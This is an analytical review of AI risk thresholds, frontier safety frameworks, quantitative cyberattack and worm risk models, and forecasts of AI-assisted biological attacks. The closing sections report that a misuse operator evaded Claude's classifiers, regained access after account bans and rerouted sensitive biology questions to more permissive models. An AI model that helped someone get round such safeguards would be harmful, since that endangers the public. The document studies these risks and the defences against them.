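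Using the previous model as a baseline can hide a rising danger, although comparing Opus 4 with its predecessor helped Anthropic notice one. Suppose an amateur's chance of making a weapon is 1% without AI, and each new generation of models adds two percentage points. A company that looks for a five-point jump over existing tools will never find one, even though the chance reaches 7% after three generations.

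Amazon's threshold for cyberattacks counts only what a model adds to other publicly available research and tools, so its baseline shifts as those change. There is a good argument for this approach, since restricting one more model prevents little harm if attackers can already get the same help elsewhere. But when every company reasons this way, each can treat the others' releases as a reason to relax its own restrictions. For new types of biological and chemical weapon, Anthropic suggests measuring what a model adds to a world that has only the best AI of 2023. That baseline stays fixed, though testers may find it harder to recreate each year.

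Companies also differ in whether they say who the attacker is. Jackson and colleagues collected their thresholds for cyberattacks, some of which appear below.

| Company | What the model would have to do | Attacker assumed |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI ("High") | Remove bottlenecks to large-scale attacks, for example by automating them from start to finish | Not stated |
| Google DeepMind | Help enough with high-impact attacks to add expected harm on a severe scale | Not stated |
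| Amazon | Enable the discovery and automated exploitation of valuable new flaws | Moderately skilled, such as someone with undergraduate-level knowledge |
| Microsoft ("High") | Help meaningfully with highly disruptive attacks | Low to medium skill |
| Magic (one of several tests) | Give a substantial chance of breaking critical infrastructure | A talented computer science undergraduate with three months and $1 million of computing power |

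If the attacker is not specified, a tester does not know whether to give the model to a student or to a professional hacker. A model might help the student a lot and the professional very little, or the reverse if only a professional could recognise its mistakes. Magic's version is the easiest to test because it specifies skill, time and money, much as RAND does. Meta instead starts from outcomes, such as a fully automated break-in to a well-protected corporate network, and works back to the abilities that would make them possible.

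### How reviewers rated the frameworks

*Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) scored twelve companies' policies against 65 weighted criteria adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Anthropic scored highest at 34% and Cohere lowest at 8%. The median was 18%. A company that copied its peers' best practice on every criterion would have scored 54%.

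| Part of the framework | Median score | Score from copying the best on every criterion |
|---|---|---|
| Identifying risks | 16% | 47% |
| Analysing and evaluating risks | 17% | 39% |
| Reducing risks | 21% | 54% |
| Governance | 20% | 75% |

Threat modelling, or working out how a danger could lead to harm, is part of identifying risks, the area with the lowest median score. Most companies scored close to zero for commitments to look for risks they did not already know about. They tended to focus on familiar categories such as biological weapons and cyberattacks.

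The frameworks were also weak on risk tolerance, which a company needs to define in order to put severe and probable risks first. Stelling and colleagues wanted each company to state the greatest probability it would accept of harm of a given severity, such as a one in 100,000 chance a year of an accident that kills 1,000 people. Every company scored below 25% on this. Many used words such as "severe" or "acceptable" without saying how to measure them.

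Stelling and colleagues also recommend pairing each measure of danger with a measure of protection. For example, a model that scored above a certain level on biological tasks might need safeguards that withstood a certain number of hours of expert attack. The company would have to explain why that pairing kept the remaining risk within its tolerance, and pause if it could not provide that protection.

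These scores measure written commitments, and a company may do more or less than it has promised. Stelling and colleagues mainly checked whether a commitment was present, not how good it was, and they accept that low scores may be natural in such a young field. Their ratings predate Anthropic's rewrite, but they had already found that several companies measured risk relative to competitors, and they warned that this could lower standards across the industry.

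### From test scores to a risk threshold

Jackson and colleagues propose using Bayesian networks to connect a model's abilities to the harm they might cause. A Bayesian network is a diagram of uncertain facts in which arrows show which facts affect which others. Each fact has a table of its probabilities for every combination of the facts with arrows pointing to it. When the analyst gets evidence about one fact, they can recalculate the probabilities of the others.

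A simple network for phishing, in which criminals send deceptive messages to steal passwords or money, might contain four facts: whether a model can write highly persuasive messages, whether it passes a test of that ability, whether criminals adopt it, and whether severe losses follow. The numbers here are invented.

Before the test, the analyst thinks there is a 30% chance that the model has the ability. A model with the ability passes 90% of the time, and one without it passes 20% of the time. Out of 1,000 such models, 270 would have the ability and pass, and 140 would pass without it. If the model passes, the probability that it has the ability therefore rises to 270 out of 410, or about 66%.

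Suppose that criminals would adopt a capable model half the time. The chance of severe losses would be 20% if they adopted it, and 2% if they ignored it or the model lacked the ability. The overall chance of severe losses is 4.7% before the test and 7.9% if the model passes. If the company has set its limit at 5%, it has to act after a pass.

If email providers then improved their filters and halved the 20% figure, the risk would fall to 4.6%, back below the limit, even though the model's ability had not changed. A threshold based on capability alone would not reflect that improvement. The company can also use the network to help choose a safeguard, by changing one probability at a time and seeing which change reduces the risk most.

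But the network requires an estimate of how likely criminals are to use the model, which capability thresholds let companies avoid making. In the example with the original filters, the company would have to act only if that chance were above about 25%. If its analysts could only narrow the chance to between 10% and 60%, the calculation would not settle whether the company had to act, though it would show them what to investigate.

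Jackson and colleagues apply the approach to AI-assisted phishing. They recommend drawing on several kinds of evidence, including benchmarks, red-team attacks and analysis of criminals' behaviour, and do not propose a single definitive threshold. Phishing suits the approach because it is common enough to supply data, unlike biological attacks.

### Who decides what is too dangerous

At present, developers mostly set their own thresholds, run the tests and decide whether a result crosses a threshold. California can fine a large developer up to $1 million for each violation of its own framework, but Stelling and colleagues note that it is unclear what would count as a violation. The law could even encourage developers to write vague frameworks, since they are less likely to violate a vague commitment. In the European Union, developers can show that they comply with the AI Act by signing a code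 of practice, which requires their frameworks to meet specified criteria.

In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) calls for American legislation requiring risk assessments, testing and outside auditing. As Mathur describes the proposal, government agencies or licensed organisations would test models, and regulators could overrule the developer and block a model's release, or even its internal use, if they found the risk unacceptable.

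The American government has so far chosen a voluntary approach. On 29 September 2026, six companies signed the one-page White House Accord on Super Intelligence. According to Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026), the accord commits them to several layers of controls and audits. President Trump called the approach "self-policing".

On 3 December officials met the signatories (Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX) to set dates. According to Reuters' *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday*, the companies agreed that by 31 December 2026 they would form internal teams and hire external auditors to monitor model safety. They are also to announce by then how they will introduce controls that, among other things, keep models from getting into computer systems unexpectedly. By 31 January 2027 they are to set minimum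 internal standards for those controls, and an independent committee of each company's board should have met to review compliance. The auditors could start work a month before the companies have to settle the standards.

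## AI-assisted cyberattacks: turning test scores into estimates of harm

A developer can use a capability threshold to decide when to add safeguards, but not to estimate how much harm they would prevent. SaferAI, an organisation that researches how to manage risks from AI, has tried to estimate that harm for cyberattacks. *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (Murray, Barrett and colleagues, 2025) sets out its general method in six steps. *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (Murray, Quarks and colleagues, 2025) applies the method to nine kinds of attack. Like the Bayesian network that Jackson and colleagues proposed for phishing, the method requires figures for what criminals will do, and SaferAI got many of these by asking experts.

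### From a scenario to a yearly loss

The first step is to choose scenarios. SaferAI defined each one by its attacker, target and method, and sorted the attackers into RAND's five classes. It favoured attacks that had been common in the past. It also kept only those in which it expected AI to make a noticeable difference, so the results cannot show how much AI adds to cybercrime as a whole. The nine scenarios range from an amateur who diverts a company's invoice payments to a top state agency that steals missile designs.

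The second step divides each scenario into four factors: the number of attackers, the attempts each one makes in a year, the chance that an attempt succeeds, and the damage if it does. The first two replace threat in the usual risk formula. SaferAI then splits the chance of success into stages, using MITRE ATT&CK, a public catalogue of attackers' methods. An attacker has to get through every stage, so the overall chance of success is the product of the chances of passing each stage, given success at the one before.

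The third step is to estimate the loss without useful help from AI. In one of the nine scenarios, gangs of about ten people attack companies with 75 to 250 employees. A gang gets in through a software flaw that the company has not fixed, copies the company's data, encrypts the originals, and demands money to unlock them and to keep the copies private.

Nobody publishes a count of such gangs, so SaferAI worked down from a larger group. It assumed that 700 groups rent ransomware from the main suppliers and that about 200 of them have around ten members. It estimated that 40% of those 200 attack companies of this size. Of these, it estimated that 40% both copy and encrypt data, and that 29% of that subset break in through software flaws. That leaves about ten gangs, and less or more generous assumptions gave a range of 1 to 40.

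SaferAI estimated the number of attempts a gang makes each year in three ways. It got about 150 from the hours a gang could work, 350 from the gang's known successes, and 400 from its need for roughly one ransom a month. SaferAI settled on 200. The two higher estimates assumed that about one attempt in ten succeeds, but the chances SaferAI gave to the separate stages multiply to only 6.4%. Using 6.4% would have raised those estimates to about 550 and 625.

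The average ransom is $550,000, but only about 30% of victims pay, so the expected ransom is $165,000. Recovery costs another $650,000, bringing the expected damage from each successful attack to about $0.8 million. If ten gangs each make 200 attempts a year, with a 6.4% chance of success per attempt, the expected loss is $102 million a year.

SaferAI checked this estimate against known ransom payments. If every ransomware group earned as much per person as these gangs, ransoms worldwide would total about $600 million a year, compared with a reported $813 million in 2024. The rough match supports the estimated total but not the separate factors behind it, since twice as many gangs making half as many attempts would produce the same loss. The difference matters when choosing between a measure that discourages new gangs and one that slows existing ones.

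### What a benchmark score stands for

The fourth step is to choose indicators of what an AI model can do. SaferAI considered 24 benchmarks, or standard tests, and used two. Cybench consists of puzzles from hacking competitions, and BountyBench uses real software flaws of the kind that companies pay outsiders to find.

SaferAI matched each factor in the ransomware model to one of two tests, BountyBench or Cybench. BountyBench is a natural match for breaking in, but neither test measures how well a model could negotiate a ransom. SaferAI used Cybench for negotiation because it includes cryptography puzzles, and better encryption might strengthen a gang's position. Murray and colleagues acknowledge that this link is weak.

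A score of 12.5% is hard for an expert to use, so SaferAI converted each score into the hardest task the model could supposedly complete. The best AI system on BountyBench had solved five tasks, which SaferAI ranked as the 3rd, 5th, 29th, 35th and 41st easiest out of 47. Those ranks add up to 113. The numbers from 1 to 14 add up to 105, and adding 15 would exceed 113, so SaferAI treated the system as able to do the 14 easiest tasks. It had solved only two of those 14, along with three much harder ones. The experts were therefore judging an ability that tracked task difficulty more neatly than any real system's did.

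### How the Delphi rounds ran

In the fifth step, experts estimate how each level of ability would change each factor. SaferAI used a version of the Delphi method, which RAND developed in the 1950s. In a standard Delphi study, each expert writes down estimates and reasons without consulting the others. A facilitator circulates an anonymous summary, and the experts revise their answers over one or more further rounds. They can learn from one another's arguments without knowing who made them, which makes it harder for a senior or forceful member to sway the group.

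SaferAI had tried this in an earlier pilot with a single factor, the chance that an attacker succeeds in developing malware. *Scalable Delphi* (Lorenz and Fritz, 2026) reports that the experts started from a 25% chance without AI. They then estimated the chance for an attacker whose AI model could solve Cybench tasks up to each of five difficulty levels. The pilot produced a way to convert a benchmark result into a probability, but it covered only one part of one attack.

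The ransomware model needed far more estimates, 50 from each expert, because it had ten factors to assess at five levels of ability. Each estimate included a best guess, the lowest and highest plausible values, and how confident the expert was that the truth lay between them. To save time, SaferAI did not ask about stages that already had at least an 85% chance of success without AI. It approached 43 cybersecurity specialists, and nine agreed to take part. They worked alone, met online for a discussion led by superforecasters (people with unusually good forecasting records), and then worked alone again.

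The discussion showed why the experts disagreed. Some thought a lack of technical skill was not keeping new gangs out, since LockBit, a large ransomware supplier, had asked new partners for a deposit of one bitcoin. Others expected newcomers to reuse old ransomware code instead of going through a supplier. AI might help a weak gang spread through a company's network by trial and error, but the repeated attempts could also set off alarms. Some of the widest disagreement was about ransom negotiation, which many experts found hard to judge from coding tasks. SaferAI has since acknowledged that experts sometimes thought a task had little to do with the stage they were estimating. It plans to add other evidence, such as tests on simulated networks and records of real incidents.

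The experts disagreed most about quantities, such as the number of gangs and the damage per attack, and they disagreed more as the tasks got harder. Their probability estimates stayed closer together, perhaps only because a probability cannot exceed 100%. One expert gave a figure that was a third of the baseline SaferAI had supplied, and another gave the same answer at all five levels. SaferAI also checked whether experts who were far from the group's average gave wider ranges, as they might if they took the disagreement seriously. The correlation varied from 0.08 to 0.8, so some outliers were about as confident as the other experts.

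### Combining the estimates

The last step is a Monte Carlo simulation, which repeats a calculation many times with randomly drawn inputs. SaferAI fitted a curve to each expert's range for each factor. On each run, the computer picks one expert, draws a value for every factor from that expert's curves and multiplies the values to get a yearly loss. An expert who expects AI to help a lot with one stage may well expect the same for the other stages. Mixing values from different experts in a single run would therefore make very high and very low losses come up too rarely.

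The average of the curve fitted to a quantity is the lowest value, plus four times the most likely value, plus the highest value, all divided by six. If the most likely number of gangs is 10 but the true number could be anywhere from 0 to 50, the average is 15. Raising the highest value therefore raises the expected loss even when the most likely value stays the same.

SaferAI published detailed results for the ransomware model from a panel of five simulated experts with different backgrounds, all played by Claude Sonnet 4.5. The table gives the most likely values, with the 5th to 95th percentile range in brackets. The first column is SaferAI's own baseline.

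| Factor | Without AI | With the best AI of October 2025 | With AI that can do the hardest tasks used |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gangs | 10 (1–40) | 12 (4–58) | 18 (5–64) |
| Attempts per gang per year | 200 (75–500) | 215 (71–588) | 250 (72–712) |
| Chance of breaking in | 60% (25–90%) | 66% (18–93%) | 77% (25–92%) |
| Chance of running malicious code | 50% (20–90%) | 61% (10–92%) | 60% (23–90%) |
| Chance of gaining an administrator's powers | 70% (25–90%) | 76% (18–95%) | 82% (26–95%) |
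| Chance of spreading through the network | 65% (50–80%) | 70% (45–86%) | 71% (46–89%) |
| Recovery cost per attack | $650,000 ($0.3–1.5 million) | $703,000 ($0.3–1.8 million) | $761,000 ($0.4–1.5 million) |

With the AI of October 2025, the simulated loss was most likely about $103 million a year, with a range of $9 million to $1.7 billion. With AI that could do the hardest tasks, it was most likely $196 million, with a range of $30 million to $2.9 billion.

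The $103 million cannot be compared directly with the baseline of $102 million, because SaferAI calculated the baseline by multiplying the most likely values and the other figures by simulation. Multiplying the most likely values in all three cases gives about $102 million without AI, $258 million with the AI of 2025 and $590 million with the strongest AI. The totals rise this much even though no single factor doubles, because the small increases compound.

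The ranges are a bigger problem for anyone setting a budget. A measure that cost $50 million a year and halved the loss would be well worth buying if the loss were near the top of the 2025 range, but a waste of money if it were near the bottom.

### Which safeguard to buy

An analyst can rank measures with such a model by changing the factor that each measure affects and recalculating the loss. Suppose a developer could stop its AI from helping with one part of the attack, so that the factor for that part returned to its baseline. Using the most likely values, the yearly savings would be as follows.

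| What the AI no longer helps with | Saving with the AI of October 2025 | Saving with AI that can do the hardest tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Breaking in | $24 million | $127 million |
| Running malicious code | $47 million | $99 million |
| Bringing in new gangs | $43 million | $257 million |

With the AI of 2025, blocking help with running malicious code is the best choice, but its $4 million lead is far too small to be meaningful given the ranges. With the stronger AI, keeping out new gangs saves more than the other two measures combined. A developer that expected rapid progress might therefore start with checks on who is using its models. Human experts would probably have favoured keeping out new gangs even more strongly, because they often expected larger increases in quantities than the simulated panel did, while their probability estimates were similar.

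The model can also be used to compare these safeguards with measures outside AI companies. Recovery accounts for about 80% of the damage from each successful attack, so halving recovery costs, perhaps through better backups, would reduce the baseline loss by 40%. Ending ransom payments would reduce it by only 20% if gangs kept attacking as before. But gangs that could not collect ransoms would probably turn to something else, and the model does not account for this.

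It also assumes that attackers can use all of the AI's capabilities. Murray and colleagues left safeguards out because determined attackers could already get past them. They suggest accounting for safeguards later by adding the probability that an attacker gains unrestricted access. That probability should apply only to the extra loss from AI, since a gang without access can still attack without the AI. If there were a 40% chance that the gangs could get past the safeguards on the AI of 2025, the expected loss would be 40% of $258 million plus 60% of $102 million, or about $164 million. The safeguards would then reduce the expected loss by about $94 million a year.

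SaferAI also assumed that attackers would adopt AI faster than defenders, so it left out improvements in defence. This probably makes its estimates for stronger AI too high, because companies would have more time to respond before that AI arrived.

The AI of 2025 raised the expected loss in seven of the nine scenarios. None of the four factors was consistently the main reason for the increase, so a safeguard that works well against one kind of attack may do little against another. The expected loss fell in the other two scenarios, state espionage and ransomware attacks on large companies. The simulated experts thought that AI tools might mislead skilled attackers or slow them down, which is possible, but they also tended to give narrower ranges than the baseline had. If the earlier range of 0 to 50 gangs narrowed to 5 to 20, the average would fall from 15 to about 11, even if the most likely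 number stayed at 10. Part of the apparent fall in risk may therefore come from how the simulated experts expressed uncertainty.

Murray and colleagues advise against basing decisions on the exact figures for now, but think the figures can help with relative questions, such as which risks to tackle first. This is reasonable where one option leads by a wide margin. But comparisons can also be misleading, because the narrowing of ranges affected only some scenarios.

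### Many narrow questions or one broad one

Some critics would skip most of this work. They would describe a new AI model to cybersecurity experts in detail and ask how much damage it would do in a year. The experts could then allow for effects the multiplication misses, such as a surge of attacks if crime became more profitable, or heavy spending on defence if losses grew. The critics also argue that agreement on narrow questions can be misleading. If experts agree about every stage but disagree about the total, they must disagree about how the stages fit together, which SaferAI decides for them.

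SaferAI replies that experts find narrow questions easier to answer. It cites research from the 1980s and 1990s which found that dividing a question into parts improved estimates, though it accepts that this research may not apply to AI. It also worries that experts who answer one broad question may be imagining different attacks, so nobody can tell whether they really disagree. Most importantly, a single total does not show where the risk comes from.

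This last point is a strong one for ranking measures, because an expert's prediction of $500 million in damage does not show whether to spend money on backups or on checking new accounts. Critics could also ask the experts about each measure, but then they too would be dividing up the question. The critics have the better case on estimating total damage, because SaferAI concedes that errors in combining the answers might cancel out the benefit of asking narrow questions. SaferAI would like to check its models against broad estimates, but has lacked the time and the money to pay enough experts.

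The Forecasting Research Institute, which surveys experts for their predictions, already asks broad questions. In May and June 2026 it asked forecasters directly about financial losses from cybercrime. *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* explains that the institute often asked them to assume a particular pace of AI progress, so that it could partly separate the risk due to rapid progress from the rest.

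### Panels made of language models

Researchers use simulated experts partly to save time and money. A three-round Delphi study usually takes three or four months, and specialists may charge several hundred dollars an hour. SaferAI used human experts to estimate the effect of AI in only one of its nine scenarios. For the other eight, it relied on the simulated panel, and one human specialist checked the answers for anything implausible.

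SaferAI could compare the simulated panel with human experts on the ransomware model. The panel's probabilities were within 6% of the human estimates on average, but its estimates of quantities were often lower, by as much as 70%. These differences multiplied, so in some cases the human experts' estimate of the increase in total risk was more than ten times the simulated panel's. The panel also sometimes gave a lower estimate for a more capable AI, which makes no sense, because SaferAI had told it that the more capable AI could do all the easier tasks too.

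Lorenz and Fritz tested such panels on questions with known answers. They hid one AI agent's score on a cybersecurity benchmark, showed a panel the other agents' scores and asked it to estimate the missing one. Across three benchmarks, panels based on two leading models were wrong by 4.5 to 6.1 percentage points on average. Guessing the average of the other scores gave errors of 12 to 20 points.

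The panels relied heavily on knowing which AI agents they were judging. When Lorenz and Fritz removed the names of the agents and benchmarks, the estimates on two of the three benchmarks tended to move in the wrong direction. The panels were also overconfident. Their plausible ranges contained the true score only 39% to 80% of the time, depending on the benchmark. On one benchmark, the largest error was for an agent that had outperformed all the others. This is worrying because a developer with a new and more capable model would need exactly that kind of estimate.

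The test could show only that panels can predict benchmark scores. Nobody can observe the true chance that a ransomware gang would succeed with a certain AI model, so estimates of it can't be checked directly. For such questions, Lorenz and Fritz compared their panels with human ones, including those in SaferAI's pilot and ransomware study. The human and model panels agreed on most quantities and differed most on long-range forecasts and open-ended counts. But the human experts may be wrong too, and language models trained on experts' writing could repeat their mistakes.

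In the ransomware study, one gap between the human and simulated panels arose because the question was ambiguous about what to assume. Lorenz and Fritz discovered this by reading the simulated experts' reasoning. They reworded the question, ran the simulated panel again and got consistent estimates. Bringing nine human specialists back for another round would have been much harder. Still, agreement reached after rewording a question is weaker evidence than agreement on a question fixed in advance.

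A sensible compromise would be to use simulated panels to identify which estimates could change the ranking of measures, and then pay human experts to examine those. In the ransomware model, the experts' time would be better spent on the number of new gangs than on the chance of spreading through a network, because the number of gangs affects the ranking more and is the kind of estimate on which the two panels disagreed most.

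### Computer worms

SaferAI's nine scenarios do not include a worm, a program that spreads between computers by itself. One reason is that SaferAI favoured attacks that have been common, and very damaging worms are rare. Murray and colleagues accept that people are bad at estimating rare but enormous losses and suggest modelling such losses separately. *Assessing the Risk of AI-Enabled Computer Worms*, by Halstead and Righetti (2026) of the AI governance research organisation GovAI, does this for worms that destroy or lock data.

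Their main examples are two attacks from 2017, WannaCry and NotPetya, which they estimate cost about $1 billion and $10 billion. Both used tools that the US National Security Agency had developed to exploit software flaws, and that hackers had leaked in April of that year. The two attacks followed within two months, which suggests that making the tools had been the hard part. Halstead and Righetti call such tools "elite exploits", meaning that they work on more than 10 million computers, give the attacker extensive control, and do not need the victim to click on anything. They think the worst versions of the 2017 attacks could have cost around $100 billion. WannaCry stopped after seven hours only because its makers had accidentally included an off switch.

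GovAI surveyed cybersecurity experts and superforecasters between July 2025 and January 2026. Each wave had 17 to 21 respondents. GovAI asked them to imagine that access to advanced AI let a quarter of moderately skilled hackers, working alone, develop an elite exploit in three months. Unless told otherwise, they were to assume that the developer had published the model's weights without safeguards.

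GovAI asked narrow questions about attackers' abilities, their willingness to release a worm and the damage it would do. The combined answers suggested that AI would add roughly $1 billion to $10 billion a year to the expected damage from the first major worm. In answers to GovAI's broad questions, the median estimate of the chance of a worm causing at least $10 billion of damage in 2026 roughly tripled. The median estimate of total expected damage rose two- to fivefold, to tens of billions of dollars. The two approaches measured slightly different things, but both suggested an increase of billions of dollars, which gives some support to each.

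Estimates of the total were similar despite large disagreements about its parts, especially how willing states would be to release a worm and how capable middle-ranking attackers were. Willingness matters a great deal when so many people could gain the ability. The survey put the number of individual professional hackers at 10,000 to 100,000. If a quarter of them gained the ability, that would be 2,500 to 25,000 people, and even if only one in a thousand of those wanted to release a worm, there would be between 2 and 25 willing attackers. There is very little evidence that could show whether the true proportion is one in a thousand or one in a million.

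The respondents also compared two ways of reducing the risk. The developer could keep the weights private and put safeguards on its service, or it could give trusted defenders the model four months before publishing the weights. The median expert and the median superforecaster thought either policy would help, but individual estimates of the benefit varied widely. Some respondents expected safeguards to stop mainly less skilled attackers. Several doubted four months would be long enough to repair the flaws, and some thought the eventual release of the weights would undo much of the benefit.

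This disagreement affects some decisions more than others. Suppose AI would raise the expected damage from $10 billion to $30 billion a year, and experts think safeguards would prevent 10% to 50% of the increase. The safeguards would then save $2 billion to $10 billion a year, so spending $100 million on them would be worthwhile whichever expert was right. But if the estimates for early access covered the same range, the survey could not show which policy was better. A developer could avoid the choice by giving defenders early access and then keeping the weights private, though it would lose the benefits of publishing them.

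The respondents expected this level of AI ability to arrive later than now seems likely. The median expert predicted 2031 and the median superforecaster 2029, but models became much better at developing exploits in 2026, starting with Anthropic's Claude Mythos. Halstead and Righetti find it hard to rule out that a model as capable as Mythos would meet their description if somebody published its weights without safeguards. GovAI had asked what would happen if AI reached this level, so errors in the predicted dates did not affect its damage estimates. The estimates did depend on the state of defences in 2026, and would need updating as defenders began to use the same models to find and fix flaws.

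## AI-assisted biological attacks: forecasts with and without safeguards

Biological terrorist attacks have been very rare, so forecasters have much less to work with than they did for computer worms, where they could start from the attacks of 2017. Williams, Righetti and colleagues (2025) therefore relied on judgment in *Forecasting LLM-Enabled Biorisk and the Efficacy of Safeguards* (LLMs, or large language models, are the kind of AI behind chatbots). They asked 46 experts in biology and biosecurity, and 22 generalist forecasters with strong records, how likely it was that people would cause an epidemic killing more than 100,000 in 2028.

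The participants then answered again under 13 assumptions about what language models could do, and under further assumptions about safeguards. The answers about safeguards make the study useful for choosing safety measures as well as for assessing risks.

| What the experts were to assume | Median estimate for 2028 |
|---|---|
| Nothing in particular | 0.3% |
| Models match the best team of virologists on a troubleshooting test | 1.5% |
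| AI enables half of non-experts to make influenza virus | 1.25% |
| The same, with both kinds of safeguard in place | 0.4% |

One safeguard would require developers to keep the weights of leading models private and protect the models against jailbreaks. The other would legally require companies that make custom genetic material to screen customers and orders for warning signs. In the influenza scenario, AI adds 0.95 percentage points to the yearly risk, and the two safeguards together reduce that increase by 0.85 points. For an epidemic that kills 100,000 people, this reduction would save an expected 850 lives a year.

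The 0.4% is for the whole package, so it doesn't show how much each safeguard contributes. Suppose that model safeguards alone would cut the risk to 0.8% and screening alone would cut it to 0.7%. Screening would then be the better safeguard to adopt first, because it would reduce the risk by 0.55 percentage points. If developers had already put model safeguards in place, however, adding screening would reduce the risk by only 0.4 points, because the model safeguards would already have stopped some of the same attackers.

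Two of the estimates are also a little odd when compared. The median risk is lower if half of non-experts can make influenza virus than if a model does well on a virology test, though the first should be more dangerous. The experts may have thought that a model with such a score could help with more than influenza, or the difference may be noise.

The baseline is also hard to interpret, because it already includes some chance that models would gain these abilities by 2028. If an expert put that chance at 10%, the overall risk at 0.3% and the risk with the abilities at 1.5%, their estimate of the risk without the abilities would have to be about 0.17%. The abilities would then raise the risk ninefold, compared with the fivefold increase between the medians.

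### How far the forecasters disagreed

According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting biosecurity risks from large language models and the efficacy of safeguards*, 59% of the experts knew both biosecurity and laboratory biology, and the generalists gave similar results to the experts. The charts include a 95% confidence interval around each median, which shows how much the median might change with a different sample of experts. Individual experts' forecasts can vary far more than that.

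Forecasts varied widely in a later survey. For *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, Parry, Williams and colleagues asked 30 superforecasters, 30 biosecurity experts and 17 virologists about a slightly broader event, which included outbreaks that did $1 trillion of damage. The median annual probability was again 0.3%, but a quarter of the answers were at or below 0.005% and a quarter were at or above 1%, which is 200 times as high. For an epidemic that kills 100,000 people, those two probabilities imply 5 and 1,000 expected deaths a year.

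The survey also included a question whose answer the researchers could check. Active Site, a non-profit, had given 153 novices eight weeks to complete laboratory tasks involved in reconstructing a virus. It randomly assigned some to use only the internet and others to also use language models, some of which ran without their biological safeguards. The forecasters predicted how many in each group would complete all three core tasks.

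| | Internet only | Internet and language models |
|---|---|---|
| Median superforecaster | 8% | 16% |
| Median virologist | 30% | 40% |
| Median of all forecasters | 12% | 27% |
| Actual result | 6.6% | 5.2% |

The biosecurity experts' median fell between those of the other two groups. Virologists made the worst predictions despite knowing the most about the work, possibly because they had forgotten how hard it is for a beginner. The groups were small, so the differences between them could be due to chance. The 15 people who predicted the trial best put the risk of an outbreak at 0.18%, somewhat below the overall median.

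### A test passed early and a disappointing trial

Most of the experts in the 2025 study expected models to gain these abilities between 2030 and 2040. The survey ran between December 2024 and February 2025, according to TIME. By April 2025, OpenAI's o3 model had matched the best virologists on the troubleshooting test, and models had probably also met a second condition, which involved long written questions about biological threats.

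TIME reported that human-caused pandemics could therefore be five times more likely than a year earlier. That follows only if the test measures what the experts assumed it would. The laboratory trial casts some doubt on this because novices who used models from the summer of 2025 were no more likely to finish than those without them. The models may still have helped a little. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* estimates that they made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range from 0.74 to 2.62. It also finds that their users probably got further through the intermediate steps.

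Forecasters expected models to pass the test years later than they did, and to be more useful in a laboratory than they were. The later survey suggests that the early pass did not change many minds. Its forecasters answered after o3's result, and their median was still 0.3%, although they were a different group and some may not have known about the result.

Three months later, Parry and colleagues gave the forecasters the results of the trial and surveyed them again. Of the 65 who replied, 26 lowered their estimate of the risk, 30 kept it the same and nine raised it. The median fell from 0.3% to 0.2%, and the spread narrowed considerably, partly because the forecasters had also seen one another's answers.

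The forecasters also said their median estimate would rise to 0.7% if a future trial found that 25% of novices succeeded with AI and 5% without it, and to 1.3% if half succeeded with AI. They expected only 7% of novices to succeed with AI in a 2026 trial and 11% in 2030. An earlier panel badly misjudged the speed of progress, so these predictions deserve some suspicion.

### Anthropic's disclosure of September 2026

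Trials and tests cannot show whether anyone is trying to misuse a model. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (September 2026) described five cases in which researchers had used Claude models in ways that could support the development of biological weapons. Anthropic knew of no other company that had published such evidence.

In one case, Anthropic's classifiers blocked a request for help with a grant application. The proposed research, at a military institute, would have made the chikungunya virus spread more easily and evade immunity. In another, a researcher exchanged thousands of messages with Claude about how bird flu adapts to mammals. The classifiers restricted that researcher to Anthropic's weakest models, which helped mainly with data analysis and planning. Anthropic judged the uplift to be limited.

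The classifiers did not stop everything. Claude Opus 5 drafted a complete grant application on the family of viruses that includes smallpox in about an hour. The proposal focused on weakening a virus, which could help with vaccines, but the same knowledge could help someone preserve or strengthen the virus. The last two cases involved venoms and toxins with possible medical uses, which the classifiers were not designed to block.

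Anthropic does not claim that any of these scientists intended harm. It says the cases are evidence that researchers linked to states of concern regularly get around its access controls, but not that Claude has made an attack imminent. It also searched 30 days of activity associated with those states' institutions and found about 35 research efforts, most of them ordinary civilian science.

CBS News' *Anthropic says it disrupted scientists using Claude AI for possible biological weapons* misapplied one of Anthropic's caveats. It reported that the cases gave evidence of capability but could not show that anyone would use that capability to make weapons. Anthropic had written this about evaluations, and had offered the cases as an example of what evaluations cannot provide.

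The disclosure should raise an estimate of the risk more if it was much likelier in a dangerous world than in a safer one. Suppose an analyst thinks there is a 30% chance that AI has raised the yearly risk to 1.5% and a 70% chance that it is still 0.3%, for an average of 0.66%. State laboratories do dual-use research in either world, so the analyst might put the chance of a report like Anthropic's at 90% in the dangerous world and 60% in the safer one. After reading the report, the analyst should put the chance of the dangerous world at 39% and the yearly risk at about 0.77%.

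A different report could justify a much larger change. Suppose Anthropic had found that Claude had successfully coached a novice to make a dangerous virus, and that the analyst would have given such a report a 20% probability in the dangerous world and 2% in the safer one. The analyst's estimate of the yearly risk would then rise to almost 1.3%. The cases Anthropic did find involved trained scientists with laboratories, so they are weak evidence about the novices in the forecasting study. They are also the most notable cases the company found, and nobody has published a comparable count from an earlier year. On this evidence, a shift much larger than the one that followed the laboratory trial would be hard to defend.

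The disclosure matters more for the estimate with safeguards. Anthropic banned the accounts behind the chikungunya request, but the operator regained access within days and later changed its service to send sensitive biology questions to more permissive models. The experts' 0.4% estimate largely leaves out this kind of adaptation by an adversary, because it assumes that all leading models are closed and protected.

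CBS News' *Open-weight AI models are more vulnerable to manipulation and can lack oversight* describes Kimi K3, an open-weight model that its developer, Moonshot, says beats some leading closed models at certain tasks. A developer's safeguards and monitoring do not bind the users of such a model, so the 0.4% is not a forecast of what today's safeguards achieve. Screening orders for genetic material should be less affected, because it works the same way whichever model the customer consulted, although AI might also help attackers evade it.

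### The case against using the numbers

The computer scientists Narayanan and Kapoor would probably object to basing laws on any of these figures. Their article *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* is about the chance that AI causes human extinction, but much of its argument also applies to an unprecedented epidemic.

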